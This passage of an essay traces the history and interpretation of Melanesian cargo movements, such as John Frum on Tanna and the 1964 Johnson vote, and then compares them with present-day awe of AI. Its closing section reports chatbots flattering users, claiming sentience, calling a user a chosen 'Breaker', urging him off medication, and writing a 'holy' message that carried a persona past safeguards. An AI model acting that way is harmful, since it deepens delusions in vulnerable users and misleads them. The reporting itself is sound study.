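The officials were less successful at explaining what they recorded. Nicol called the followers' idea of heaven "purely materialistic" and thought idleness was their curse. The market for dried coconut had collapsed after the fall of France in 1940, and officials expected the movement to fade once people could earn money again. The price later rose, but people did not go back to work. French officials instead blamed the British, whose administration was close to the Presbyterian mission. They had a motive, because they hoped to take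 over the whole colony after the war, but the emptied churches suggest they were partly right about the mission.

Repression also helped the movement spread. Leaders exiled to other islands stirred up unrest there, and imprisoned men came home with more authority. Tabani thinks the movement drew much of its legitimacy from what its members had suffered. The Gregorys add that a common enemy kept followers united. After officials decided in October 1956 to treat belief in John Frum as a religion and stop prosecuting it, old divisions among the followers soon reappeared.

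### Flags, elections and tourists

Two leaders, Nakomaha and Nampas, returned to Sulphur Bay from detention in January 1957. On 15 February they raised red flags in front of about 2,000 people who were hoping to see John Frum. Nampas said the flags were a pledge from John Frum and the Americans, while his opponents said he had stolen them from an American fuel dump. The date became the movement's annual holiday, and Friday became its sabbath, when people from villages across the island came to sing hymns and dance until morning.

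On the holiday, men and boys with "USA" painted on their chests march with bamboo rifles. Former policemen had already put on a drill show on Tanna in 1922, so the march may not be a simple copy of the American army. According to Lindstrom, the movement raised its first real American flag only in 1978, probably after getting it from a yacht. A tourist from Venice, California, supplied a second one the following year. Visitors also mailed uniforms and badges to Sulphur Bay in return for its hospitality, and the leaders might hold a special flag-raising for a visitor they thought important enough.

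That makes the ceremonies harder to interpret. A flag that one tourist brought and villagers raised for another is poor evidence that anyone was waiting for a cargo plane. By the late 1990s, Tabani feared that selling the rituals to tour operators and film-makers would turn the whole movement into a show (*Dreams of Unity, Traditions of Division*, 2009). Money also caused quarrels, especially over the fees tourists paid to climb Yasur, the volcano near Sulphur Bay. But the Friday dances and the annual holiday were also religious occasions for the people who held them, and accepting visitors' money does not show that they prayed insincerely.

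The movement also became a political party, and its candidates won a seat in the national assembly in 1975, 1977 and 1979. The French, who had once helped to suppress it, now courted it as an ally against the mainly Presbyterian and English-speaking Vanuaaku Party, which wanted early independence. They gave Sulphur Bay a boat with two outboard motors and the use of a Land Cruiser. The French Resident Commissioner began attending the February ceremonies, and in 1978 he watched the American flag being raised there.

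After the Vanuaaku Party won the 1979 election, John Frum leaders and their allies declared the southern islands independent. In May 1980 their supporters took two government officials prisoner. In June they marched across Tanna to free men the police had arrested, and someone shot and killed Alexis Iolou, the John Frum member of the assembly. Lindstrom thinks hopes of American help influenced the revolt. An American libertarian group called the Phoenix Foundation was in fact looking for an island on which to start a new country. It produced a constitution for Tanna in 1979, but this made little impression there.

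Vanuatu's new government, which lost power in 1991, treated the movement as a threat. Later governments were friendlier and presented the followers as early defenders of *kastom*. The movement won another seat in parliament in 1998 and has won several more since.

### How outsiders described the movement

The journalists and scholars who came to Tanna asked different questions, which explains some of their disagreement about cargo. David Attenborough arrived with a film crew in 1959, looking for a "mysterious cargo cult". He pressed Nampas to say what goods people wanted, and suggested refrigerators, trucks and aeroplanes. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes Nampas as looking perplexed and avoiding the question. In the film, Attenborough wonders whether Nampas is a rogue, a madman or merely deluded, then decides delusion is too harsh a word for a religion. The interview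 is weak evidence of what followers wanted, because Attenborough had suggested the goods himself.

Guiart's 1956 monograph was the first thorough study of the John Frum movement. He had sometimes used "cargo cult" in earlier papers, but he came to prefer "neo-pagan" and "proto-nationalist", and years later he called "cargo cult" *un faux nom*, a false name. He blamed the movement mainly on the Presbyterian mission. Charles McLeod, a missionary on the east coast, called this a libel and argued that the arrival of rival churches had unsettled people. The two explanations are compatible, since rival churches gave people who were tired of the Presbyterian mission an alternative.

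Guiart's work also has weaknesses. He spent only six months on Tanna in 1952 and walked from village to village, so he had little time for long conversations. He worked for a French research institute that wanted to help govern the colonies, and he recommended better schools and local councils as a remedy for the movement. He later claimed to have persuaded the government to free its prisoners, but Lindstrom notes that some were not released until 1956 and that a more tolerant British commissioner, who arrived in 1955, may deserve the credit. Still, Guiart's view that the movement was mainly a revolt against the mission fits the evidence from 1941 much better than the view that its followers wanted refrigerators.

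Scholars disagree about whether the movement continued older rivalries. Before colonial rule, people on Tanna belonged to one of two opposed groups, the Numurukwen and the Koyometa. Later they divided into Christians and pagans, and in the 1970s into supporters and opponents of the Vanuaaku Party. The geographer Joël Bonnemaison saw the later divisions as continuing the first, while Lindstrom thinks each one replaced the one before. If Bonnemaison was right, some villages may have joined John Frum mainly because their old enemies were Presbyterians, whatever they thought of his prophecies.

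Lindstrom's main finding is that the followers' hopes changed. In 1940 they wanted cooperation and then *kastom*, and during the war they wanted American soldiers and goods. By the late 1970s they told him they wanted Americans to teach them to build and run factories, so they could make the things they had to buy. He wrote more recently that most supporters do not actively expect cargo ships or planes, and that they credit John Frum with saving *kastom*.

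This is hard to reconcile with Smithsonian magazine's *In John They Trust*, in which the journalist Paul Raffaele visits the village of Lamakara for the February holiday. An elder tells him that John Frum has promised radios, trucks, iceboxes and Coca-Cola, and singers ask when the cargo is coming. Raffaele may have heard what people thought a visitor wanted to hear, but that isn't reason enough to dismiss all of it, and some followers probably do hope for goods. His article is less reliable on causes. It quotes the anthropologist Kirk Huffman as saying that such movements begin when the outside world "suddenly descends on remote, indigenous tribes", but it also dates John Frum's first appearance to the late 1930s, before the Americans came.

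### The prophets and their rivals

John Frum is a spirit who appears mostly in dreams, so power has belonged to whoever could claim to speak with him. The founders at Green Point lost their monopoly on that claim within a year. In July 1941 children at Sulphur Bay saw three spirits who were said to be his sons, and ambitious young men there, including Nakomaha and Nampas, soon claimed the best connections with him. The Green Point people never joined the Sulphur Bay branch, and Tabani writes that they refused to sing its hymns or dance to its guitars.

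Almost all the prophets have been men. Lispet, one of Nampas's daughters, was an exception. For several decades she cured the sick and solved people's problems by contacting John Frum in a language only he understood. Her clients brought flowers and a little money, and her popularity greatly annoyed the male prophets.

The most serious challenge came from Fred Nase, who had worked on Korean fishing boats and came home with a message from the morning star. He predicted that Lake Siwi, below the volcano, would disappear. In 2000 it burst its banks during heavy rain and drained into the sea, damaging Sulphur Bay. Tabani estimates that about a third of Tanna's people soon joined Nase's Unity Movement, which combined John Frum, Christianity and *kastom*. Two local Presbyterian leaders had promoted him at first. Tabani thinks they wanted revenge for 1941 and hoped to bring John Frum's followers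 back to Christianity. Instead the two leaders took up John Frum beliefs, and their church stopped protecting them.

The Sulphur Bay organization split into three groups. Isaac Wan, its leading prophet, took his followers to Lamakara, while others stayed in the old village or followed Nase to a new settlement called New Jerusalem. Christian pastors and John Frum prophets asked the government for help against Nase, and in 2003 the police burned New Jerusalem. The groups also fought one another. Smithsonian magazine describes a clash in which more than 400 young men used axes, bows and slingshots, and 25 people were badly hurt.

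Isaac Wan told Raffaele that John Frum looked like an American and often came from the volcano to advise him. This gave Wan considerable freedom to define America. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq made the United States unpopular on Tanna, he taught that Satan had possessed President Bush's government. He said Osama bin Laden was a true friend of America and of John Frum, who had given bin Laden sacred stones from Tanna. Wan had visited the United States in 1995 and had come home impressed by its wealth but saddened by its poverty, guns and pollution.

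Wan's followers prayed to a spirit they thought of as American, so the movement does include worship of a foreigner. But no visitor could use that worship to command them. When Raffaele asked Wan why he still believed after sixty years without cargo, he replied, "You Christians have been waiting 2,000 years for Jesus to return to earth". Wan died on 7 November 2021, and his sons succeeded him.

### Living foreigners and Prince Philip

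Followers also gave a few living Europeans a place in their stories, though not because of their technology. A British district agent named Bristow made his French colleague stop using islanders for forced labour. Tabani reports that followers then praised Bristow as a hidden son of Noah. The praise did not help him govern them, and in 1995 he told an interviewer that his attempts to control the movement had been futile. When the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff brought scientific equipment to the Yasur volcano in 1959, John Frum leaders decided he was a magician who had come to capture the power of its spirits, and they stopped his experiments.

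On Tanna, Prince Philip came closest to being a living foreigner with his own worshippers. The Gregorys describe the origin of one gift exchange involving him. While they were on the island, the British Resident Commissioner toured it to explain that independence was coming. A village spokesman reminded him, in what sounded like a riddle, that people had once given pigs and kava to an earlier commissioner, and asked whether he knew or cared. The commissioner asked several people what the question meant. In 1978 he returned with five clay pipes and a signed photograph of Prince Philip.

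The Gregorys treat this as settling a debt, because a gift on Tanna called for one in return and the British were about to leave without giving one. Nothing in their description suggests that the villagers asked for a god's portrait or prayed to it. However, Tabani cites a study of a Prince Philip movement in the village of Iounhanan, and says the movement's members believe that John Frum was really the Duke of Edinburgh and that all the other groups have failed to recognize him.

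In the story journalists usually report, Philip was the son of a mountain spirit from Tanna. He travelled across the sea, married a powerful woman, and would one day come home. His followers reportedly sent him a pig-killing club and received a photograph of him holding it. In 2007, five men from Tanna met him at Windsor Castle. Press accounts are weaker evidence of belief than long fieldwork, and visitors may have encouraged the more colourful versions. But the story resembles what Tabani heard about John Frum, whose followers believe he is a foreigner yet has existed since Tanna was created.

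If villagers did think of Philip in this way, they were claiming a powerful man as a relative rather than worshipping a stranger because they could not explain his ships or aircraft. A relative should exchange gifts and come home, so kinship also gave them a claim on him. Philip was important because he was married to the Queen while Britain still helped to rule the islands, and he had no machines that other Europeans lacked. The devotion seems to have lasted for decades, but the exchanges did not require anyone to obey him.

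Philip died on 9 April 2021. News reports described mourning in the villages that revered him, and some followers discussed whether Prince Charles might take his place.

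## Comparing the movements: where they arose and whether they are one kind of thing

Villagers in many parts of Melanesia saw European ships, aircraft and tinned food, but only some of them started movements like those on Tanna and in Madang. To find out why, researchers would have to compare many places, including some where no movement arose.

### The surveys of 1957 and 1979

Worsley's survey covered some sixty movements, from Fiji to the western half of New Guinea. Steinbauer's, 22 years later, listed 185. Tabani notes that scholars have studied such movements mostly through documents and much less by observing them. A movement was therefore unlikely to appear in a survey unless an official, a missionary or an anthropologist had written about it.

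Administrators had no reason to open a file on a village where nothing happened, and they wrote more when they were more worried. Some of the apparent growth in movements from the 1940s may therefore only mean that they were looking harder.

So the surveys can show what the recorded movements had in common, but not how often people who saw strange machines started one. Even if every movement on Steinbauer's list had arisen near a mission, that would be weak evidence of a link between the two if most villages without a movement were near missions too.

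Officials also disagreed about what counted as a cargo cult. McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, describes a dispute over the Tommy Kabu movement in the Purari River delta of Papua. Senior administrators saw it as economic development, while patrol officers on the spot saw it as a dangerous cargo cult. Among the Yangoru Boiken, in the Sepik region of New Guinea, officials seem to have mistakenly praised people for business activity that many participants regarded as a way to get cargo.

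### What each explanation predicts

If Mair was right that envy of European goods drove the movements, they should have arisen wherever people could see the goods but not get them, and followers should have cared mainly about goods. But many prophets also made demands about conduct. Lindstrom describes the Naked Cult on Espiritu Santo, in the New Hebrides, whose followers were supposed to have sex in public. Husbands were not to show jealousy, because it would disturb the group's harmony. Leaders elsewhere told people to stop stealing, or to throw their colonial money into the sea. Followers may have thought cargo would come only if they behaved well, since leaders often blamed disorder when it didn't come, but envy doesn't explain why they thought it depended on harmony.

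Worsley argued that the movements' main function was to unite people. Many Melanesians lived in small groups that had often fought one another, and colonial rule gave them shared grievances but no shared organization. A prophet who spoke for one clan's spirits could lead only that clan, but one with a message from a higher power could "weld previously hostile and separate groups together into a new unity". Guiart similarly called the movements "forerunners of Melanesian nationalism".

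On this view, movements should arise among people who live under colonial rule and have no wider political body, and should fade once they have one. Worsley thought the movements were already fading. Time's *The Cargo Cults* (1959) quotes him as saying that islanders were turning to trade unions and native councils, and that it was "unlikely that any major movement along cargo-cult lines will recur". He was roughly right, but the decline came later than he expected.

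In 1962 David Aberle applied his theory of relative deprivation, the gap between what people have and what they think they should have, to such movements. The theory predicts movements among people whose expectations have risen, not necessarily among the poorest. Yali's disappointment over the houses he thought the Australians had promised fits this well. But almost everyone under colonial rule had such a gap, so the theory can explain any movement after the event unless somebody measures the gap beforehand.

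McDowell looked instead at how people thought change happens. She worked in Bun, in the Sepik region, where people believed change was always sudden and total, as when a ritual turns a boy into a man. When the first villager to leave for school returned and started a youth club, many older people thought it might signal a new age, and a rumour spread among the women that the club would force them into prostitution. Villagers planted each new cash crop enthusiastically, expecting it to make them the equals of Europeans, and neglected it when it earned only a little. Just before Papua New Guinea's independence in 1975, they hurriedly arranged marriages and settled debts because they expected a cataclysm.

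McDowell argues that oppression and deprivation explain why people wanted change, while their ideas about change explain how they pursued it. The same expectations should therefore appear in business, politics and church life, and she cites many cases where they did. Among the Kaliai of New Britain, the anthropologists David and Dorothy Counts compared villagers who followed a movement called the Story with neighbours who invested in cash crops and companies. The Story's followers expected snow to fall and a perfect age to begin when it melted. Their neighbours expected much the same from the signing of independence. This is good evidence that people who joined a movement did not think very differently from those who didn't, but it also means that ideas about change can't explain why only some Kaliai joined.

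In 1973 the psychiatrist Burton-Bradley attributed the movements to mental disorder. If he was right, the prophets should have been visibly ill, and movements should have kept appearing whoever governed. Some prophets may have been ill, but their illness hardly explains why nearly all the Presbyterians on Tanna stayed away from church on the same Sunday, or why new movements became rare after independence.

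In *Like Fire*, their book on Paliau's movement, Schwartz and Smith (2021) argue that anthropologists rely too much on oppression and deprivation to explain millenarian movements, since suffering is universal and the movements are not. They emphasize "personified causation", the habit of assuming that somebody, human or otherwise, intended whatever happens. To someone who thinks this way, poverty must be somebody's doing, and a powerful being could end it overnight. They see the same habit in American conspiracy theories, and it fits the belief in Manus that white people were hiding the secret of their wealth. But they also call the habit nearly universal, so their objection to suffering as an explanation applies to it too. They answer that the habit is especially strong in Melanesia, which may help explain why Melanesia had so many movements but not why one village had a movement and the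 next did not.

### Sackett's proposal and three imagined villages

In 1974 the anthropologist L. Sackett published a short note on why movements arose in some places and not others. According to Lindstrom, he held that the community had to be at a middle distance from colonial authority and its own leaders had to be weak.

Three hypothetical villages, Harbour, Ridge and Headwater, lie in one district. Harbour is half an hour's walk from the government station. Its men unload ships and work in the store, where they see the trader write orders and open the crates when they arrive. They dislike paying tax, but they can buy cloth and ask where it comes from.

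Ridge is two days inland. A patrol comes twice a year to collect the head tax and make people clear a road. Young men go away to plantations and come back with a knife and a blanket. Ridge has no store or school, so nobody there learns how such things are made or ordered.

Headwater is another ten days' walk into the mountains. Steel axes reach it through trade with other villages, and an aircraft sometimes passes overhead, but no official has ever come.

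Sackett would expect a movement at Ridge, where people put up with the government's interference but get neither its goods nor its knowledge. Harbour has better access to both, and Headwater has no quarrel with the government yet. Even at Ridge, strong leaders could silence a prophet before he gathered a following.

If exposure to strange technology were enough to start the movement, it should arise in Harbour, which sees the most machines. Headwater, where nobody can explain the aircraft, would be the most likely place if mystery mattered most. Exposure also can't explain why, of two villages like Ridge with the same knives and blankets, the one with a stronger headman would behave differently.

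But a more careful version of the technology explanation also points to Ridge. People there know European goods well enough to want them, but not well enough to understand where they come from. So distance alone can't show whether grievance or ignorance is the cause. A researcher would also need a village that paid the tax but had a good school, and one that had plenty of unexplained goods but no government.

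A fair test of Sackett's proposal would require defining "middle distance" and "weak leaders" in advance, then checking every village in a district to see which had movements. Lindstrom mentions no such test, and the known cases are mixed. Distance can't explain why Arihave joined the Vailala movement and neighbouring Orokolo did not, though leadership might. The villagers who planned to rise against the Germans in 1904 lived close to the town of Madang. Sackett could reply that the Germans shared little with them, but that would change the meaning of "distance". The Kamano in the Highlands performed rites after hearing only rumours of white men, long before anyone taxed them.

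Lindstrom suggests that the proposal might also explain why the movements declined after the 1970s, since local authority grew stronger and social distances shrank, though the end of colonial rule could explain it too.

### The vote for President Johnson

A comparison of two neighbouring islands gives some support to the part of Sackett's proposal about leaders. *The Theater of Politics* (Billings 1992) contrasts the Tikana of northern New Ireland with the Lavongai of New Hanover. The two peoples grew the same crops and lived under the same Australian administration. Tikana villages had recognized leaders, who organized large ceremonies for the dead that drew people from many villages. The Lavongai had no leaders who regularly acted beyond their own villages, and they told Billings that they disliked following anyone. In 1964 about half of the Lavongai tried to elect US President Lyndon Johnson.

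The Australians were holding elections for a new House of Assembly, and most villagers on New Hanover didn't know or didn't like the candidates. Some Lavongai had worked with American soldiers during the war and remembered them as generous. American military map-makers had recently spent several months on a mountain on the island. A man named Pengai sent his brother to ask the map-makers who had succeeded President Kennedy.

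On 15 February 1964, officials arrived at the Methodist mission at Ranmelek and found "We want Johnson of America" written on a blackboard beside the ballot box. They turned the board around and called the first village to vote. A man named Yaman stepped forward and told them that the vote was already on the board. When he asked the crowd whether this was true, everyone shouted "Yes!" and ran away.

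Officials toured the villages to explain that Johnson was not a candidate, but people said they wanted to vote for him anyway. They also refused to pay tax to the local council. The government sent tax collectors with eighty police, and arrests continued for three years.

Billings interprets all this as improvised political theatre that nobody directed and that relied mainly on mockery. People laughed as they retold the scene at the mission, and on church holidays they acted out the arrests and played the armed officials as clowns. On her reading, the officials' patient explanations achieved so little because people had not misunderstood the list of candidates. But the people were also serious. Many went to jail, and they really did want Americans to govern them. Billings may also have missed part of the story, because some followers hid their religious hopes from her, including a dream of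 turning New Hanover into a Garden of Eden.

The movement soon became a farmers' association, which planted coconuts on communal land. An American Catholic priest, Bernard Miller, helped followers found it. Opponents told officials that the association was a cover and that its members were still waiting for free American cargo. In 1968 the association's president, Walla Guk Guk, became head of the council that his followers had refused to fund, and he and his supporters abolished it by vote. In 1972 he won the assembly seat that people had wanted for Johnson.

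Weak leadership is only part of the explanation. Voters on New Hanover's north coast were also Lavongai, but they used the ballot box as officials asked. After thirty-five years of fieldwork, Billings (2002), in *Cargo cult as theater*, still placed the vote among movements that people mainly regard as responses to European colonialism. Neither work describes followers praying to Johnson or taking him for a god. They wanted an American ruler because they remembered how Americans had treated them.

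### Whether "cargo cult" names one kind of thing

Officials called the Johnson voters a cargo cult, so the label covered both a satirical vote and villagers waiting in cemeteries for their dead. McDowell argues that cargo cults "do not exist". She accepts that the events happened but thinks the category is a mistake. She follows the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's argument about totemism, the supposed institution in which clans identify with animals or plants. Lévi-Strauss thought scholars had taken a few cases of people classifying the world around them and made them look strange by separating them from other such cases. McDowell says the same of cargo cults, which she considers one example of how people try to bring about change. The anthropologist who studied the movement on Karavar called it a cargo cult, though its leaders called it "business".

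Martha Kaplan argues on historical grounds that the Tuka movement in nineteenth-century Fiji, which Worsley had included in his survey, was "neither cargo nor cult". Tabani quotes her argument that Tuka became a "thing" in the minds of colonial officers, who drafted laws against it, deported its practitioners and gave it its own heading in their files. Later scholars who used those files treated the heading as a description. This is a strong reason to be cautious about archives, though officials who invent a heading may still be recording something that people did.

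Hermann's 2004 proposal to write the term only with a line through it belongs to the same criticism. In his 1993 book, Lindstrom asks why outsiders enjoy the stories so much. He thinks they express a Western idea that desire can never be satisfied, so a cargo story resembles a story of unrequited love. George Marcus called the book brilliant in a review but objected to this ending. He complained that Lindstrom, after carefully tracing how other writers used the term for their own purposes, did the same. The psychoanalysts who inspired Lindstrom never mentioned cargo cults. His theory may explain why the stories are popular in the West, but it can't explain why people on Manus destroyed their canoes.

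The term's defenders start from events like that one. Holger Jebens accepts that the term covers a confusing mixture, but says the mixture "cannot be claimed to exist in the minds of Western observers alone". Ton Otto values the literature as a basis for comparison, and Joel Robbins thinks the classic studies and the unpublished reports are still essential for comparing millenarian movements. Tabani, crediting the historian James Clifford, adds the practical point that everyone who hears "cargo cult" knows at once what it refers to. This is the weakest of their arguments, because many people only think they know, and believe that islanders worshipped aircraft or American soldiers.

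Both sides are partly right. The label "cargo cult" is useful for finding cases, since a researcher who avoided it would miss most of the evidence. But it is a poor basis for counting them, because not all of Steinbauer's 185 movements involved people worshipping technologically superior newcomers, and nobody can assume that they all had the same cause.

### After independence

As independence approached, people at first formed new expectations. Among the Abelam of the Sepik region, some people heard that bombs would fall or that Jesus would come and kill those who stayed away from church. Others expected the spirits to bring cargo, and several older movements revived.

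New movements nevertheless became rare, and several older ones turned into churches or political associations. A review of *Like Fire* describes Wind Nation, Paliau's church, as active and more formal than before, alongside half a dozen other congregations. Members have also reinterpreted its past. In 2015 some told Smith that people had thrown their valuables into the sea in 1947 as an act of "repentance", an explanation that Schwartz and Smith say nobody gave Schwartz in the 1950s.

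On New Hanover, the provincial and national governments had given up trying to collect taxes by 1980. The farmers' association held an independence march in 1983, and Walla demanded an American-style presidency. Billings found that followers had won the power to make some of their own decisions but not the help they wanted in developing the island.

Independence seems to have done more to end movements against colonial rule than to end millenarian hopes of sudden wealth or salvation, which survived in other forms. Lindstrom mentions numbers games, dubious money-making schemes on the internet, and churches that promise health and riches. Schwartz and Smith consider some of today's Pentecostal churches, with their passion for "spiritual warfare", less humane than Paliau's movement ever was.

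Western New Guinea, which Indonesia annexed in the 1960s, did not become independent. Movements against Indonesian rule continue there, as Worsley's theory would predict, and some writers have called them cargo cults. Lindstrom advises caution with the label, because it makes a serious campaign for self-rule easier to dismiss.

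## Awe and devotion among users of present AI systems

Nobody tested how well villagers at Vailala or on Tanna understood European goods, so comparing the Melanesian movements can't show how much ignorance and how much grievance contributed to them. Researchers can test today's AI users, and if people revere capable machines because they don't understand them, the users who know least about AI should revere it most. Marketing researchers have come closest to checking this, by asking who is most eager to use AI. Separately, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who came to believe that a chatbot was divine or had chosen them. All this work concerns systems already on the market, none of them superhuman.

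### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who objectively knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. In four polls, most people expected those who knew more to want AI more.

Study 1 compared 27 countries. In countries with more AI expertise, judged from indicators such as job titles and coursework, fewer people agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Where expertise was twice as high, agreement averaged about six percentage points lower, or under four once the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy. Comparing countries can't show whether the people within each country who knew less about AI liked it more, so the other six studies tested individuals with 17 or 25 multiple-choice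 questions about AI. The last column of the table gives the average change in receptivity with each extra correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
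| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General attitude to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel, in two groups | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 for tasks that seem to need human qualities, +0.08 for other tasks |

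The differences are modest. In Study 4, participants who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored about one point closer to preferring a human. In Study 3, test scores alone accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in use.

Tully and colleagues explain the link by how magical AI seems. In Study 4 they asked people whether AI seems magical, supernatural or like wizardry. People with lower test scores agreed more, which on the study's figures could account for roughly a tenth to a third of the link. Study 5 added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. Low scorers again found AI more magical, and they reported more awe, but they also feared it more and thought it less capable. From the popular claim, one would expect them to think it more capable. Fear is easier to reconcile with reverence, as the Mikaru showed when they gave pigs to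 visitors they dreaded.

The kind of task also mattered. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical when it does something that appears to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour. It seems less mysterious to someone who knows that software can predict which jokes people will like by matching patterns. In Study 6, the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on it was weaker for tasks that people considered objective. In Study 7, one group judged tasks such as writing an opinion piece or counselling the dying, and those who knew less about AI were again keener on it. The other group judged tasks such as checking facts or analysing medical test results, and those who knew more were keener. Not understanding how AI works therefore went with greater enthusiasm only when the AI seemed to be doing something human.

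All seven studies measured what people knew and did not try to change it, so they can't show that ignorance caused the enthusiasm. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers asked 1,032 people to consider songs written by AI, which they described to some as "enchanting and magical" and to others as "practical and efficient". The wording made no detectable difference to how likely people were to use AI for a friend's birthday song, and it did not clearly change the effect of literacy. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) tells marketers that emphasizing the "magic" of AI can encourage people to adopt it. The experiment does not support that advice, though one paragraph of advertising may be too little to change how AI seems to people.

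Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and land near the middle of the preference scale, and so will seem keener on AI than people who prefer a human. The researchers used attention checks to detect careless answers. In Study 2, 42 percent of the students failed the check, but excluding them did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

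### Receptivity, worship and deference

Receptivity in these studies means choosing AI for a job, which involves no prayer or offering. A student who would let a chatbot write a poem about falling in love in Venice is treating it as a ghostwriter. Studies 6 and 7 come nearer to measuring deference because participants chose who should make the "key decision" in tasks such as hiring and firing. But someone may prefer an algorithm because he distrusts managers, and the researchers did not ask whether participants thought AI had divine authority. The statement that AI seems supernatural comes closest to attributing divinity to it, but the researchers averaged it with milder statements, and people can call something magical, such as a card trick, without believing it is divine.

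### A reanalysis and some contrary results

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the data from Study 3, which had asked about tools people had used. The overall link between lower literacy and greater use held up. When he separated the tools, however, the link was strong only for four kinds that most participants had never tried, such as image generators and meditation apps. The odds that someone had tried one of these fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra literacy. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds fell by about 6 percent, which could easily be chance. With the original study's controls, participants with lower literacy scores did report using writing assistants more often, so he avoids calling the effect zero.

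This fits poorly with the explanation based on magic. A chatbot that writes fluent prose seems more human than an app that takes notes, so the effect should be strongest for the chatbot. Inouzhe Valdes did not test the role of magic, and participants may already have been too used to ChatGPT to feel awe. His analysis also covers the same 401 people, so it isn't an independent replication.

Other research is mixed. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered uses of AI less acceptable, while AI skills alone made no clear difference. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more tolerant of writers who used AI. People can misjudge their own literacy, so this second finding doesn't refute results from a test of knowledge. But neither finding supports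 a general rule that ignorance makes people welcome AI.

### Users who thought a chatbot was divine or had chosen them

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined news articles from April to June 2025 and found 17 detailed accounts of psychosis linked to chatbots (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) warns that these are not clinically validated case reports. The title of the team's preprint referred to how AI might be "fueling psychosis". The journal version, by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, has a more cautious title, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*.

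According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the 17 cases had three common themes. People believed they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they had a romantic or other close bond with it. The cases can't all be counted as worship, because someone can think a chatbot is conscious without thinking it is a god. A later review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sorted the cases into four themes, so the categories depend partly on who sorts them. Scientific American adds that people have long had delusions about new technology, such as radios that listen to them or satellites that spy on them. Those are delusions of persecution, which suggests that people can build delusions around a mysterious device without revering it.

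PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* retells two of the press stories. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. Its replies described him as one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. He spent up to 16 hours a day on these conversations before he realized something was wrong. In the other story, a teacher's partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor that gave titles such as "spiral starchild". ChatGPT gave both users an exalted role, which neither Cortés nor Cook offered to the people he met.

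*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One user discussed a psychedelic drug and new discoveries in physics with the chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet who would unify figures from various religions. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described this personality as "holy", and the user pasted it into one conversation after another. The repeated pasting resembles ritual, but it was also a practical way to bring back a character the user wanted for sexual role play.

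Moore and colleagues had another AI model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. About 21 percent presented the chatbot as sentient. These figures suggest that users believe they are special because the chatbot keeps agreeing that they are, rather than because of ignorance. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sycophancy and invented answers act on vulnerabilities a user already has.

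*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a user who revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can become confident of something false if the chatbot is sycophantic enough. The model can't be used to estimate how often this happens to real people. The chat logs also can't be used to determine whether flattery or ignorance is the explanation, because Moore and colleagues asked participants about their experience and a few personal details but did not test what they knew about AI.

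### Why the cases give neither a rate nor a cause

The Human Line Project, a support organization for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time of the sycophancy model. Some of these cases involved people who thought they had made a great mathematical discovery, so this figure also doesn't count only people who believe a chatbot is divine. Moore and colleagues also cite Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

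These collections, like the surveys of Melanesian movements, can't be used to estimate a rate, because they include few people to whom nothing happened. Reporters look for striking stories, and support groups attract people who already believe that a chatbot harmed them. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports a much larger figure from OpenAI, which estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But the figure includes users who were already ill, and it doesn't measure what they believed about the chatbot. To find out how many of these cases ChatGPT caused, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

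Individual case reports contain more medical detail, but they often suggest other causes. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He began spending most of his evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis, so the chatbot can't have given him this belief. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin attribute the mania itself to substance use. The chatbots may have worsened both men's illnesses without causing them.

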